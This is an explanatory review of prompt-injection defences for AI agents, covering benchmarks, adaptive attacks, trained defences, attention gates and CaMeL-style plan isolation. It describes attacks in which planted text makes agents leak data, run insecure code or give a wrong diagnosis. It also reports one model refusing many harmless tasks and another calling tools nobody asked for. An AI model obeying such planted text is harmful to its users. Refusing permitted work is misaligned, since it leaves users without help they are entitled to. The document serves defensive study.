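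OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection and 99.99% robust to direct attempts to override its order of authority, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The first figure leaves a failure rate of almost 3%, but we can't compare it with Anthropic's without knowing how many attempts each attacker had. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

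These rates are far below the 61% success rate of authority spoofing, a fixed attack, against GPT-5.6 in LongPIBench. Some of the gap may be real progress, but both the tasks and the models differ.

Tests also differ in the kind of attacker they use. Anthropic has tested its browser extension with an internal adaptive attacker that tries and combines many techniques already known to work. This attacker is harder to resist than a fixed list of attacks, but it could miss an approach that nobody has thought of yet. Public contests help find new approaches. Gray Swan has run a large one on indirect injection, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI.

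Even an attack success rate of zero may depend on the benchmark. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which uses long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, attacks succeeded on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor says it knows of no other benchmark with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. As an AI security company, PromptArmor benefits from finding such failures, but one real success is enough to show that a model with a rate of zero on another benchmark can still be attacked successfully.

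### How much effort to allow the attacker

Testing a defence against unlimited effort is severe, since few attackers come close to that. For a hiring tool, fixed attacks reasonably imitate applicants who copy hidden text from the internet, and the protection that Akdemir and Levy measured is worth having. An assistant that can read a company's confidential files may attract a far more persistent attacker, so the adaptive results matter more there.

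Making attacks harder and more resource-intensive is also a legitimate goal. Shi and colleagues note that most defences aim for this because formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings. Nasr and colleagues similarly consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

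The AgentDojo results give a rough idea of how much cost the prompt defences add. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries to find a successful text with no defence, and 14 with either spotlighting or sandwiching. On Llama-3.3-70B, the median was 14 with no defence, 14 with spotlighting and 17 with sandwiching. The choice of model made more difference: with no added defence, the median was 37 for Meta SecAlign and 58 for GPT-5 Mini. (These medians leave out scenarios where the search failed, so they understate how hard GPT-5 Mini was to attack.)

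Querying the agent may be much harder and riskier outside the laboratory. The search had access to the agent's response after each attempt, but someone who emails Priya usually won't see what her assistant did, and a series of odd messages might make her suspicious. The attacker could practise on their own account with the same product, though without her mailbox or her developer's system prompt. The AgentDojo results don't show how successful the search would be under these conditions, which is a separate question from whether the defence can be broken at all.

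These results also do not rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues say this was not their aim, since they used different attacks and benchmarks for different defences. When attacks succeed 99% of the time against one defence and 100% against another, both rates are also too close to the maximum to show which defence is better. The comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, in which a hardened prompt with reminders beat delimiters, is therefore still useful for choosing between the two against casual attackers. But a developer who adopts the better one should still assume that a determined attacker will get through, and limit what the assistant can do when that happens.

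Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Their attack would have been certain to fail against these defences in most of the scenarios, because the planted text arrives too late to change the plan. But such an agent can't do tasks where the next step depends on what it reads.

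## Building the separation into the model

Spotlighting and sandwiching don't change the model and rely on it to interpret the marks or the reminder correctly. Anyone who can change the model's weights can also train it with examples to ignore instructions from the wrong source, or alter its internal computation so that each token is labeled with its source. Researchers tried training first, and the later designs mostly address its failures.

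### Training on ranked instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. They still wanted it to follow lower-ranked instructions that didn't conflict with higher-ranked ones, such as a user's request that a car dealer's chatbot speak Spanish. To teach this, they split requests, such as a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across messages of different rank and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the system message. When an instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, they mostly trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

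Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests, and by up to 34% on types of attack that Wallace and colleagues had left out of the training data. They also tried a form of prompt anchoring, a system message that spelled out the ranking. Training worked much better than the message alone, though adding the message to the trained model sometimes improved it slightly. The trained model was also more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks.

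Wallace and colleagues simplified an important case in training by treating every instruction the model met while browsing or using a tool as one to ignore. They said later versions should refine this. It's also uncertain how much the model learned about which instructions outrank others. GPT-3.5 became less sensitive to where an instruction came from when Wang, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned it on similar data.

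More recent work has added levels to the instruction hierarchy. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level hierarchy and a training method that accounts for how serious each violation is.

### From reserved separators to preference pairs

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) used only two levels, instruction and data, but made the boundary harder to fake. (This Chen, who also led the work on SecAlign, Meta SecAlign and SecPO below, is not the one who tested sandwiching.) The application passes the instruction and the data separately to a small program, which joins them using separators made of reserved tokens. Before joining them, the program deletes any text in the data that would turn into one of these tokens. It repeats this until it finds nothing more, because deleting one string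 can join the text on either side into another. An email can then contain text that resembles a separator, but not a real one.

They then trained the model to ignore instructions in the data. Half of the training examples were ordinary. In the other half, if an example had a data part, they added an instruction from another example to the data and kept the original answer as the correct one.

Before this training, a fake answer combined with the real separators worked 96% of the time. Afterward, handwritten attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time on the two trained models, but an automated attack that used the model's internals still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama-7B and 56% on Mistral-7B.

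*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri et al., 2024) attributes StruQ's weakness to its training objective. StruQ makes the right answer more likely, but so many answers are possible that this barely reduces the chance of any particular wrong one. SecAlign therefore trains the model on pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to reject. In one example, the instruction is to write a Python function for the task in the data. The task is to determine whether a number is prime, and a question planted at the end of the data asks whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. Both answers come from an existing dataset, so nobody has to write attacks or label answers by hand.

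Training on such pairs minimises the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r(y_w) - \log r(y_l)]\big), \qquad r(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the input with the planted question, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to input $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for a copy frozen before training. Their ratio $r(y)$ is above 1 if training has made the answer more likely. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the function becomes more likely than before training, and when the dinosaur answer becomes less likely.

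On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the strongest attack succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. The test was narrow, since the planted instruction always asked for the same word and came at the end of the data.

That position also mattered in training. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Llama-3.3-70B in *Meta-SecAlign* and found that it could make the model unusable as an agent. All the planted instructions in training came at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's first step, the last instruction is the user's request, so the model sometimes returned nothing.

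Moving about half of the planted instructions to the beginning of the data raised the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 15.5% to 84.5%, but only when the original model wrote the training answers. With answers from an older model, the share stayed at 15.5%.

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time against Meta SecAlign, compared with 14.7% against the original model. Nasr and colleagues later used an adaptive search to get past Meta SecAlign in 96% of scenarios, and its smaller version failed on long documents.

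### Adding the source to every token

In all these methods, the model has to work out a token's source from separators that may be thousands of tokens away. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that this signal is likely to fade in long texts, and they attach the source to every token instead. A model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Their method adds a second list that depends only on the source:

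$$e_m = E(x_m) + S(h_m)$$

$E(x_m)$ is the usual embedding of token $x_m$, and $S(h_m)$ is a learned list of numbers, of the same length, for the token's source $h_m$. The source is the system, the user, the data or the model's own output. The word "reply" in Dana's email would therefore start out as different numbers from "reply" in Priya's request.

In one test, Wu and colleagues compared two versions of Llama-2-13B, one with the added numbers and one with only reserved separators. When both were trained on ordinary examples without attacks, attacks succeeded 34% of the time on average against the first version and 49% against the second. When the training data included attacks, both versions stopped almost all attacks of the kind they had seen. Attacks that planted text at both the beginning and the end of the data succeeded 10% of the time with the added numbers and 17% without. Wu and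 colleagues acknowledge that the method offers limited protection against adaptive attacks.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of untrusted tokens instead of adding to them. They take the numbers in pairs and turn each pair by 90 degrees:

$$(a, b) \rightarrow (-b, a)$$

For example, the pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotation is fixed, so the model only has to learn how to use it. The rotation also puts the two versions of a word at right angles, so from the first layer onwards they are easy to tell apart.

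ASIDE raised the separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. This score, from Zverev's earlier work, compares how a model treats the same question as an instruction and as data. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on the benchmark where ASIDE helped most, and from 45% to 36% where it helped least. The training data contained no attacks, so the gain came from the rotation itself.

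In the same experiments, Wu and colleagues' added numbers gave almost no benefit. One possible reason is that Zverev and colleagues used a stronger comparison model, which had both separators and a prompt explaining which block was data.

### A gate on every attention head

Changing the embeddings marks where a token came from but relies on later layers to use that information. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) instead changes the attention calculation, where planted text and instructions compete directly.

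Their method assigns every token to one of three channels:

- The trusted channel holds the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own output.
- The untrusted channel holds tool results, such as Dana's email.
- The template channel holds the tokens of the chat format, including role labels.

Each attention head then learns how much weight to give each channel. Earlier research found that different heads do different jobs, such as copying text or following instructions. A head that identifies instructions could therefore give the email little weight, while another still uses it for the summary.

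In the usual calculation, the score $s_{ij}$ determines how much weight token $i$ gives to token $j$. With gates, the weight becomes

$$\tilde a_{ij} = \frac{\sigma(g_{c_i c_j})\,\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \sigma(g_{c_i c_k})\,\exp(s_{ik})}$$

Here $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the channels of the two tokens, and $k$ runs over all tokens up to $i$. The head learns a number $g_{c_i c_j}$ for each pair of channels. The function $\sigma$ is the same as in SecAlign's loss, so each gate $\sigma(g_{c_i c_j})$ lies between 0 and 1. A gate near 1 leaves a token's influence nearly unchanged, and a gate near 0 almost removes it.

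Suppose a head gives equal scores to one token from Priya's request and one from Dana's email. Without gates, each gets a weight of 0.5. If the gates are 1 for the request and 0.1 for the email, the weights become

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.1} \approx 0.91 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.1}{1 + 0.1} \approx 0.09$$

(In Shilov and colleagues' own illustration, the trusted text gets a weight of 0.99, which would need a gate of about 0.01.) The gates reduce the email's influence but don't cap it. If the email had 99 such tokens, the request's token would get a weight of about 0.09, up from 0.01 without gates. A long document can therefore still outweigh a short instruction in a head whose gate is partly open.

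If all the gates in a head are equal, they cancel out and the head works as before. Training starts with equal gates and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It uses the same kind of preference pairs as Meta SecAlign, but adjusts only 46,080 parameters in Llama-3.3-70B, compared with Meta SecAlign's 349 million.

Letting each head learn its own gates worked better than turning down untrusted text by the same amount in every head, which Shilov and colleagues also tried in gpt-oss-20b. When they cut the untrusted text's weight to about a tenth of normal, relative to other text, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time, but the model completed only 50.8% of the attacked tasks. With learned gates, the attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time and the model completed 59.6% of the tasks.

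Most heads learned to shift attention away from untrusted text, but a minority shifted towards it. To find out what this minority does, Shilov and colleagues asked the model to summarise emails and flag any planted instructions. It flagged 11% of them without gates, 28% with gates only on the heads that attend more to untrusted text, and 3% with all the gates on. The complete defence therefore makes the model less likely to warn Priya about an attempted attack.

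The researchers also ran Ye and colleagues' role probes on the gated model. Planted commands had lower user scores than before, and the probe identified tool results much more accurately.

### Adaptive attacks on the gated models

The main test used RL-Hammer, in which a small language model learns by trial and error to rewrite an attacker's goal into text that works on a particular target. Shilov and colleagues trained separate attackers against the undefended model, the Meta SecAlign version, the gated version and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, then tried each attacker on the other targets. An attack succeeded if the agent's first tool call was to the attacker's tool. The table shows the highest success rate, in per cent, that any attacker reached on 100 new goals.

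| Model | No defence | Meta SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97 | 85 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99 | 82 | 1 |

Fixed attacks on the same benchmark never succeeded against any of the three versions of gpt-oss-20b, so they would not have revealed these differences. GPT-5.6 Luna also resisted every fixed attack, but the attacker trained against it succeeded 36% of the time. A fairly small open model with gates therefore did better on this benchmark than a commercial one.

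The 10% may understate the risk. It came from the attacker trained on Meta SecAlign. The attacker trained on the gated model itself reached only 3%, but it had few successes to learn from during training. A method that depends less on early successes might do better.

Attackers who can see inside the model can still get through. Shilov and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol adapt an existing automated attack to the gated gpt-oss-20b over 50 rounds. The adapted attack eventually succeeded in half of the cases on both benchmarks. This took about three times as much computation as on the undefended model, whereas Meta SecAlign hardly changed the amount needed. Tripling the computation may deter some attackers, but not one with a large budget.

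### Utility, later turns and tool use

Training on attacks can also teach a model unwanted behavior. Researchers often test a model by showing it a few solved examples before the real question. With five examples in the same message as the question, Meta SecAlign scored 16% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, compared with 56% for the undefended Llama. It often answered one of the examples instead of the question. It scored 54% when each example had its own turn in the conversation, so the low score came from the layout rather than a loss of knowledge.

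Shilov and colleagues also gave the Llama models conversations of three unrelated requests, one of which came with untrusted data. The undefended and gated models carried out almost all the requests, but Meta SecAlign carried out only 43% of the second requests when the data came with them. When the data came with the first request, Meta SecAlign carried out 71% of the second requests and 82% of the third.

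In one conversation, the user first asked about Thai food and then how to make chocolate chip cookies, a dish named in the data. The model gave a recipe for pad thai instead. The user then asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, and the model talked about pad thai again. An email assistant that made the same mistake might handle Priya's first request well and her follow-up badly.

The table compares the three versions of Llama-3.3-70B, in per cent. The attacks in it are fixed.

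| Measure | No defence | Meta SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, five examples in one message | 56.3 | 16.1 | 54.8 |
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 53.7 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| AgentDojo attack success | 23.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| AgentDyn tasks completed | 33.7 | 41.7 | 18.3 |
| AgentDyn attack success | 18.5 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| LLMail attack success | 2.1 | 12.7 | 0.0 |

On LLMail, a benchmark of email summaries, Meta SecAlign made attacks more successful. It called tools in about 30% of its answers, although the user had asked only for a summary, and sometimes included details the attacker had supplied.

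The gates did worst on AgentDyn, where the agent has to change its next step in response to what it reads. The share of tasks completed fell by almost half, and by a similar amount when the tasks were under attack, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On gpt-oss-20b there was no such loss, and the gated model completed about as many attacked AgentDyn tasks as the undefended one. The problem may therefore lie in how the gates work on this Llama model, but a developer would need to check for it.

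ASIDE failed badly as an agent. Shilov and colleagues had to adapt it to gpt-oss-20b themselves, and the best version they found completed 9 of 95 AgentDojo tasks when there was no attack. In 79 of the 95, it never obtained a result from a tool. For example, when asked to carry out the tasks on a to-do list, it wrote that it was fetching the list and then stopped. ASIDE's developers had trained and tested it on single exchanges, not on tool use, so this doesn't contradict their results. But a low attack success rate for ASIDE is little evidence that the model would be usable as an email agent.

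Shilov and colleagues think the gates avoid many of these failures because they can change so little. All the methods learned from similar single exchanges, and training that can adjust millions of parameters may pick up accidental features of those exchanges. They acknowledge that more varied training data might also repair Meta SecAlign.

### SecPO: stronger attacks and a different reference

In *SecPO* (October 2026), Chen, Peng and colleagues changed two things and showed that training can do much better than Meta SecAlign.

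The first was the strength of the attacks used in training. Meta SecAlign learned from simple planted instructions. For SecPO, an attacking model tried up to 240 versions of each planted instruction against the model during training, and the most successful version was used to train it.

The second was the frozen copy in the loss. SecAlign's loss compares the model in training with the undefended model on the same attacked input, where the undefended model may be, say, a hundred times more likely to answer the planted dinosaur question than to write the function. A model that has become equally likely to do either then counts as a large improvement, so the loss pushes it less strongly toward the function. SecPO replaces $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ with the undefended model's probability for the same answer when the planted text is absent. The undefended model already prefers the function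 on that clean input, so the loss still pushes the equally split model strongly toward the function.

In tests of simple instructions, an adaptive search with 800 attempts per case succeeded 93.7% of the time against Qwen3.6-27B trained with Meta SecAlign's method. Using stronger attacks in training lowered the rate to 60.9%, and adding the new loss lowered it further to 13.3%.

On AgentDojo, Chen and colleagues repeated the evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues had used. It succeeded in 81.3% of scenarios with no defence, 78.8% with Meta SecAlign and 8.8% with SecPO. The last figure represents seven successes in 80 scenarios, so the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 17%. In all three versions, the agent also repeated the user's request as it worked (sandwiching). Sandwiching alone therefore can't explain the difference, but the results with training reflect both measures together.

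SecPO also did well against attacks that resemble the user's task. This resemblance makes hidden requests for a good review so hard to stop. In 481 such cases from the DTaP benchmark, 12.3% of fixed attacks succeeded against SecPO, compared with 55.1% against Meta SecAlign. In one case, the user wanted a diagnosis and the planted text was an instruction to give a plausible but wrong one. The SecPO model gave the right diagnosis.

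Training hardly affected the model's ordinary work. It completed 71.7% of AgentDyn's tasks, the same as before. In one task, it looked up the rating of a pair of running shoes the user had bought, found that it was below the user's limit, and ordered a better pair within the budget. The data contained no instruction to do this, and the model used the rating only as information, as the user had asked.

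These results weaken the case that a defence needs to change the architecture to withstand adaptive attacks. They don't show which method is better, because the published tests of SecPO and Heads of Security used different models and mostly different attacks. SecPO's main tests switched off the models' reasoning, and its nine measures of utility don't include the three-turn conversations that exposed Meta SecAlign's problems. Neither paper's main comparison includes LongPIBench, so it is unclear whether either method works on long documents. The two methods could also be combined, since Chen and colleagues say their training suits models with architectural defences.

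Attacks still succeeded against SecPO in 140 DTaP cases, and in 75 of these the agent also completed the user's task. In one, a project's README file contained a claim that an unrelated piece of insecure code was required for the tests to pass, and the agent wrote and ran that code while making the repair the user wanted. The adaptive attacks on sandwiching often used the same approach.

### Who decides which text is untrusted

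StruQ, SecAlign, ASIDE, Heads of Security and SecPO all depend on the application to mark which text is untrusted. This is easy when an email arrives through a mail tool. But an email that Priya pastes into her own message would normally go into the trusted channel, where the gates treat it like her own words. Heads of Security also treats the model's own output as trusted, so if a summary repeats a planted instruction, the copy in the summary reaches the next turn as trusted text.

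A labelling mistake may do more harm in a trained model, because the model has learned to give more influence to text with a privileged label. Correct labelling therefore becomes a security requirement in itself. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) makes this argument about role labels in general.

The application must also decide whether the model may follow anything in the untrusted text. Chen and colleagues distinguish three goals for a defence, which would lead to different behaviour with Dana's email:

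- Disregard the planted instruction. The summary says that the kitchen will close on Friday and may leave out Dana's request for a reply.
- Treat the instruction as information. The summary says that Dana wants everyone to reply with "confirmed", but the assistant sends nothing.
- Follow the instruction if the user's request allows it. If Priya has asked the assistant to send whatever reply Dana needs, it sends the confirmation.

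SecPO and SecAlign both train models toward the first goal, because the preferred answer is always the one the model would give without the planted text. Such training could encourage models to leave out planted content they should report, which Hermon and colleagues found some models do. Heads of Security aims at the second goal but trains on the same kind of pairs, which may be why the gated model so rarely flags an attack. Chen and colleagues consider the third goal an open problem and warn that an instruction can be relevant to the user's task even if the user hasn't authorised it.

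Commercial models face this problem too. Claude Opus 5 did well in the injection tests that Anthropic reported, but Chen and colleagues found that it completed only 70.0% of AgentDyn's tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. They attribute much of the shortfall to unnecessary refusals, though part of the gap could be chance because AgentDyn has only 60 tasks.

A strict separation is wrong for some jobs. Shilov and colleagues give the example of installing a software package, where the agent has to follow instructions in the documentation. A developer could move the documentation to the trusted channel, but then any instruction an attacker had added to it would also be trusted.

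## Keeping untrusted text out of the context that decides

Training and attention gates still leave Dana's email in the same context as Priya's request. An application can instead make model calls with separate contexts, so that the model choosing the actions never reads the email. This is the strongest form of context segmentation, because it doesn't rely on a model to interpret a mark or label correctly.

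### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the developer assumes an attacker could take it over at any moment. A controller, ordinary software, passes material between them.

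Suppose Priya asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model issues a command to fetch it, and the controller stores Dana's message under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model receives only that name. Its next command is to summarize VAR1, so the controller passes the message to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. The privileged model then issues a command to show VAR2 to Priya. Neither Dana's words nor the summary enters the context in which a model chooses tools.

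Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only picks from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it on, since a word from a list can't carry a new instruction.

He also called his solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one programming mistake could let untrusted text reach the privileged model. It doesn't protect Priya if she pastes the untrusted text into her own request. A summary could also mislead Priya herself, for example with an instruction to copy private data into a form on a website.

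### CaMeL, one request at a time

Google DeepMind designed CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") to close another gap in the proposal. Debenedetti and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), and Willison uses their example to explain the gap in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the name of the document. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. If someone has planted text in the notes, that model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the document there.

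In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program, in a restricted version of Python, from the user's request alone. A simplified program for this request might be:

```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
title    = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
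```

Here `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model, which reads the notes and returns a value. The privileged model doesn't see that value.

A purpose-built interpreter then runs the program and tags every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on checking such plans in advance, the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as no more trustworthy than the notes.

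Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tags and allows or blocks the call. A policy for sending email might allow known, trusted addresses and require the user's approval for any other. If the notes haven't been tampered with and Bob is a known contact, the interpreter sends the document without asking for approval. If planted text has changed the address, the program still has the same five lines, but the interpreter stops at the last one and asks for approval. The user then has to notice that the address isn't Bob's.

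The split could also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own device. The provider of the larger planning model would then never see the documents.

### What the design guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted text can affect which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it can't add a step, however persuasive it is. No warning, delimiter or trained model can guarantee this.

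The guarantee doesn't ensure that the values are correct. Text planted in the notes could lead the quarantined model to return the wrong title, and Bob would receive a different document unless a policy barred him from reading it. A planted email could also produce an empty summary. Priya can read the summary on her screen without a further tool call, so there may be nothing for a policy to check. For the same reason, a quarantined model reviewing a paper could still follow a hidden request for a high score.

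A plan can also let untrusted text determine which tools the agent calls. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that could call each tool if those instructions required it, and with CaMeL's policies switched off, an attack succeeded through this loop.

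The policies depend on accurate tracking, and Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's. The interpreter marks a variable as secret when the program changes it under a secret condition. If the condition makes the program skip the change, the variable stays marked as public, even though its unchanged value reveals the secret. The other leak comes from rerunning failed programs. Whether a policy stopped a run can reveal one bit of a secret, and enough reruns can reveal all of it. The practical danger may be modest, because an attacker who can't write the program has to hope that the planner writes one with such a leak.

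Python's flexible features make a program difficult to analyse before running it, so such gaps are harder to rule out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) therefore proposes replacing Python with a simpler language designed for security. Garby and colleagues built their own language and used the proof checker Lean to prove a property called noninterference. Roughly, this means that changing a secret can't change what an outsider observes, except by affecting whether the program finishes.

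Developers can also run tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network connections a program can reach. This protection is coarser than CaMeL's. If the sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can still lead the model to put confidential data into a plausible message. CaMeL checks each call based on where its data came from, so the two work well together.

### FIDES

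Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, also tracks data with labels but lets the planner choose one step at a time. If a tool result is less trusted than the current context, FIDES hides it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner may open the variable, but the whole context then takes on the lower label, and policies block consequential actions from that context. When a value $z$ combines $x$ and $y$, its labels follow from theirs:

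$$\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y), \qquad \text{writers}(z) = \text{writers}(x) \cup \text{writers}(y)$$

If Priya, Dana and Bob may read one file, and Priya, Bob and a contractor may read another, only Priya and Bob may read a text based on both. Anyone who could have edited either file could have influenced that text.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an undefended agent and none on FIDES with its policies on. FIDES completed between 41% and 59% of the legitimate tasks, depending on the setting, compared with 70% to 99% for the undefended agent. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

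### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models in October 2026. They adapted AgentDojo by dividing the tools in each setting among two to four specialised agents. An orchestrator receives the user's request and delegates parts of it to them. This hardly changed the difficulty, as undefended models completed 72% of the tasks on average, compared with 71% in the original. Every agent ran CaMeL without policies, so the table shows the effect of fixing the plan in advance. All numbers are percentages.

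| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 24.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

The two newest models lost 13 to 16 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 34 to 40. Fable 5 scored low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps after recognising a benchmark about prompt injection. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91% without CaMeL and 84% with it.

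The newest models also had the least to gain on this test, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any help. But the attacks were fixed, and a guarantee should also hold against adaptive ones.

Most of the lost tasks needed a step that became apparent only after a tool returned its result. An ordinary agent can add the step, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps already in its program. The planner also has to write code for outputs it will never see, so the researchers had to specify each tool's exact output format in the tool's description.

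Switching on the policies reduces task completion more. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With the policies off, it completed 67% of the runs on GPT-5.2 and 71% on the open model MiMo-v2.5. With them on, it completed 37.5% on both. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were so few tasks and the margins of error exceed 20 points. But a different system with comparable policies had a similar drop on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, from 15 of 21 completed to 8.

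In return, the policies stopped the few attacks that the fixed plan had missed. Five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs across the two models without the policies, and none succeeded in 588 runs with them. The fixed plan missed so few partly because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that the plan would never include. In the other 47, a step already in the plan could serve the attacker, as when the user wants to make a payment and the attacker wants to receive one. An attacker who concentrated on falsifying values in those plans would probably get past the fixed plan more often, leaving more attacks for the policies to stop.

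Garby and colleagues' own agent lost less utility. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, its planner can declare that a protected action may use a particular untrusted value. With enforcement always on, the agent completed 75% of the banking runs on GPT-5.2. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models, both on a task in which the user asked the agent to make a payment according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. CaMeL's developers say their system isn't meant to stop this kind of attack. Provenance can show that a payment instruction came from the file the user named, but not whether the bill is genuine.

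### Instructions that pass between agents

Even with CaMeL on every agent, a few attacks on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, and all of them crossed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate this with a request to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. The orchestrator gets the data from a database agent and sends the summary in a message to a notification agent. The notification agent treats that message as its user's request, so its planner reads it. When the database contained a planted instruction, the notification agent's program gained a step that emailed the data to an outsider.

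Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but untrusted text became trusted when it passed between them, much as it does when Priya pastes an email into her own message.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each handover into an instruction and a set of data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner can't see the data. None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against it on any of the five models. The share of tasks completed fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0% on GPT-5.5 and from 38.1% to 24.7% on GPT-4.1, but it hardly fell on Fable 5.

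### Who writes the policies

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain its security policies, and that users who see too many approval requests may start approving everything. Willison considers it the first credible defence against prompt injection that doesn't simply add more AI, but he worries about anything that makes users think about security policies.

Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, propose basing the rules behind CaMeL and FIDES on a profile of each agent's purpose and limits, built from the company's rules, the agent's role and its configuration. In more than 10,000 AgentDojo runs, a detector using such profiles reached an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for one that read the raw configuration. The profiles could help a company notice an agent going beyond its job, but someone would still have to turn them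 into rules an interpreter can enforce.

### When the plan depends on the document

Some requests are hard to turn into a program in advance. Priya might ask the assistant to deal with whatever Dana needs, which the assistant can learn only by reading Dana's email. Wang and colleagues found that most benchmarks lack such tasks, although AgentDojo has some. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, mostly in banking and Slack, as ones where the right actions depend on what a tool returns.

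The planner often needs to know very little. If a user asks for three emails to be checked and any proposed meeting added to the calendar, FIDES can limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no to whether there is a meeting. The planner reads that answer, which can't contain an instruction because it carries only a single bit. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the details into a hidden variable for the calendar tool. A planted email can still produce a false yes and put a bogus meeting in the calendar.

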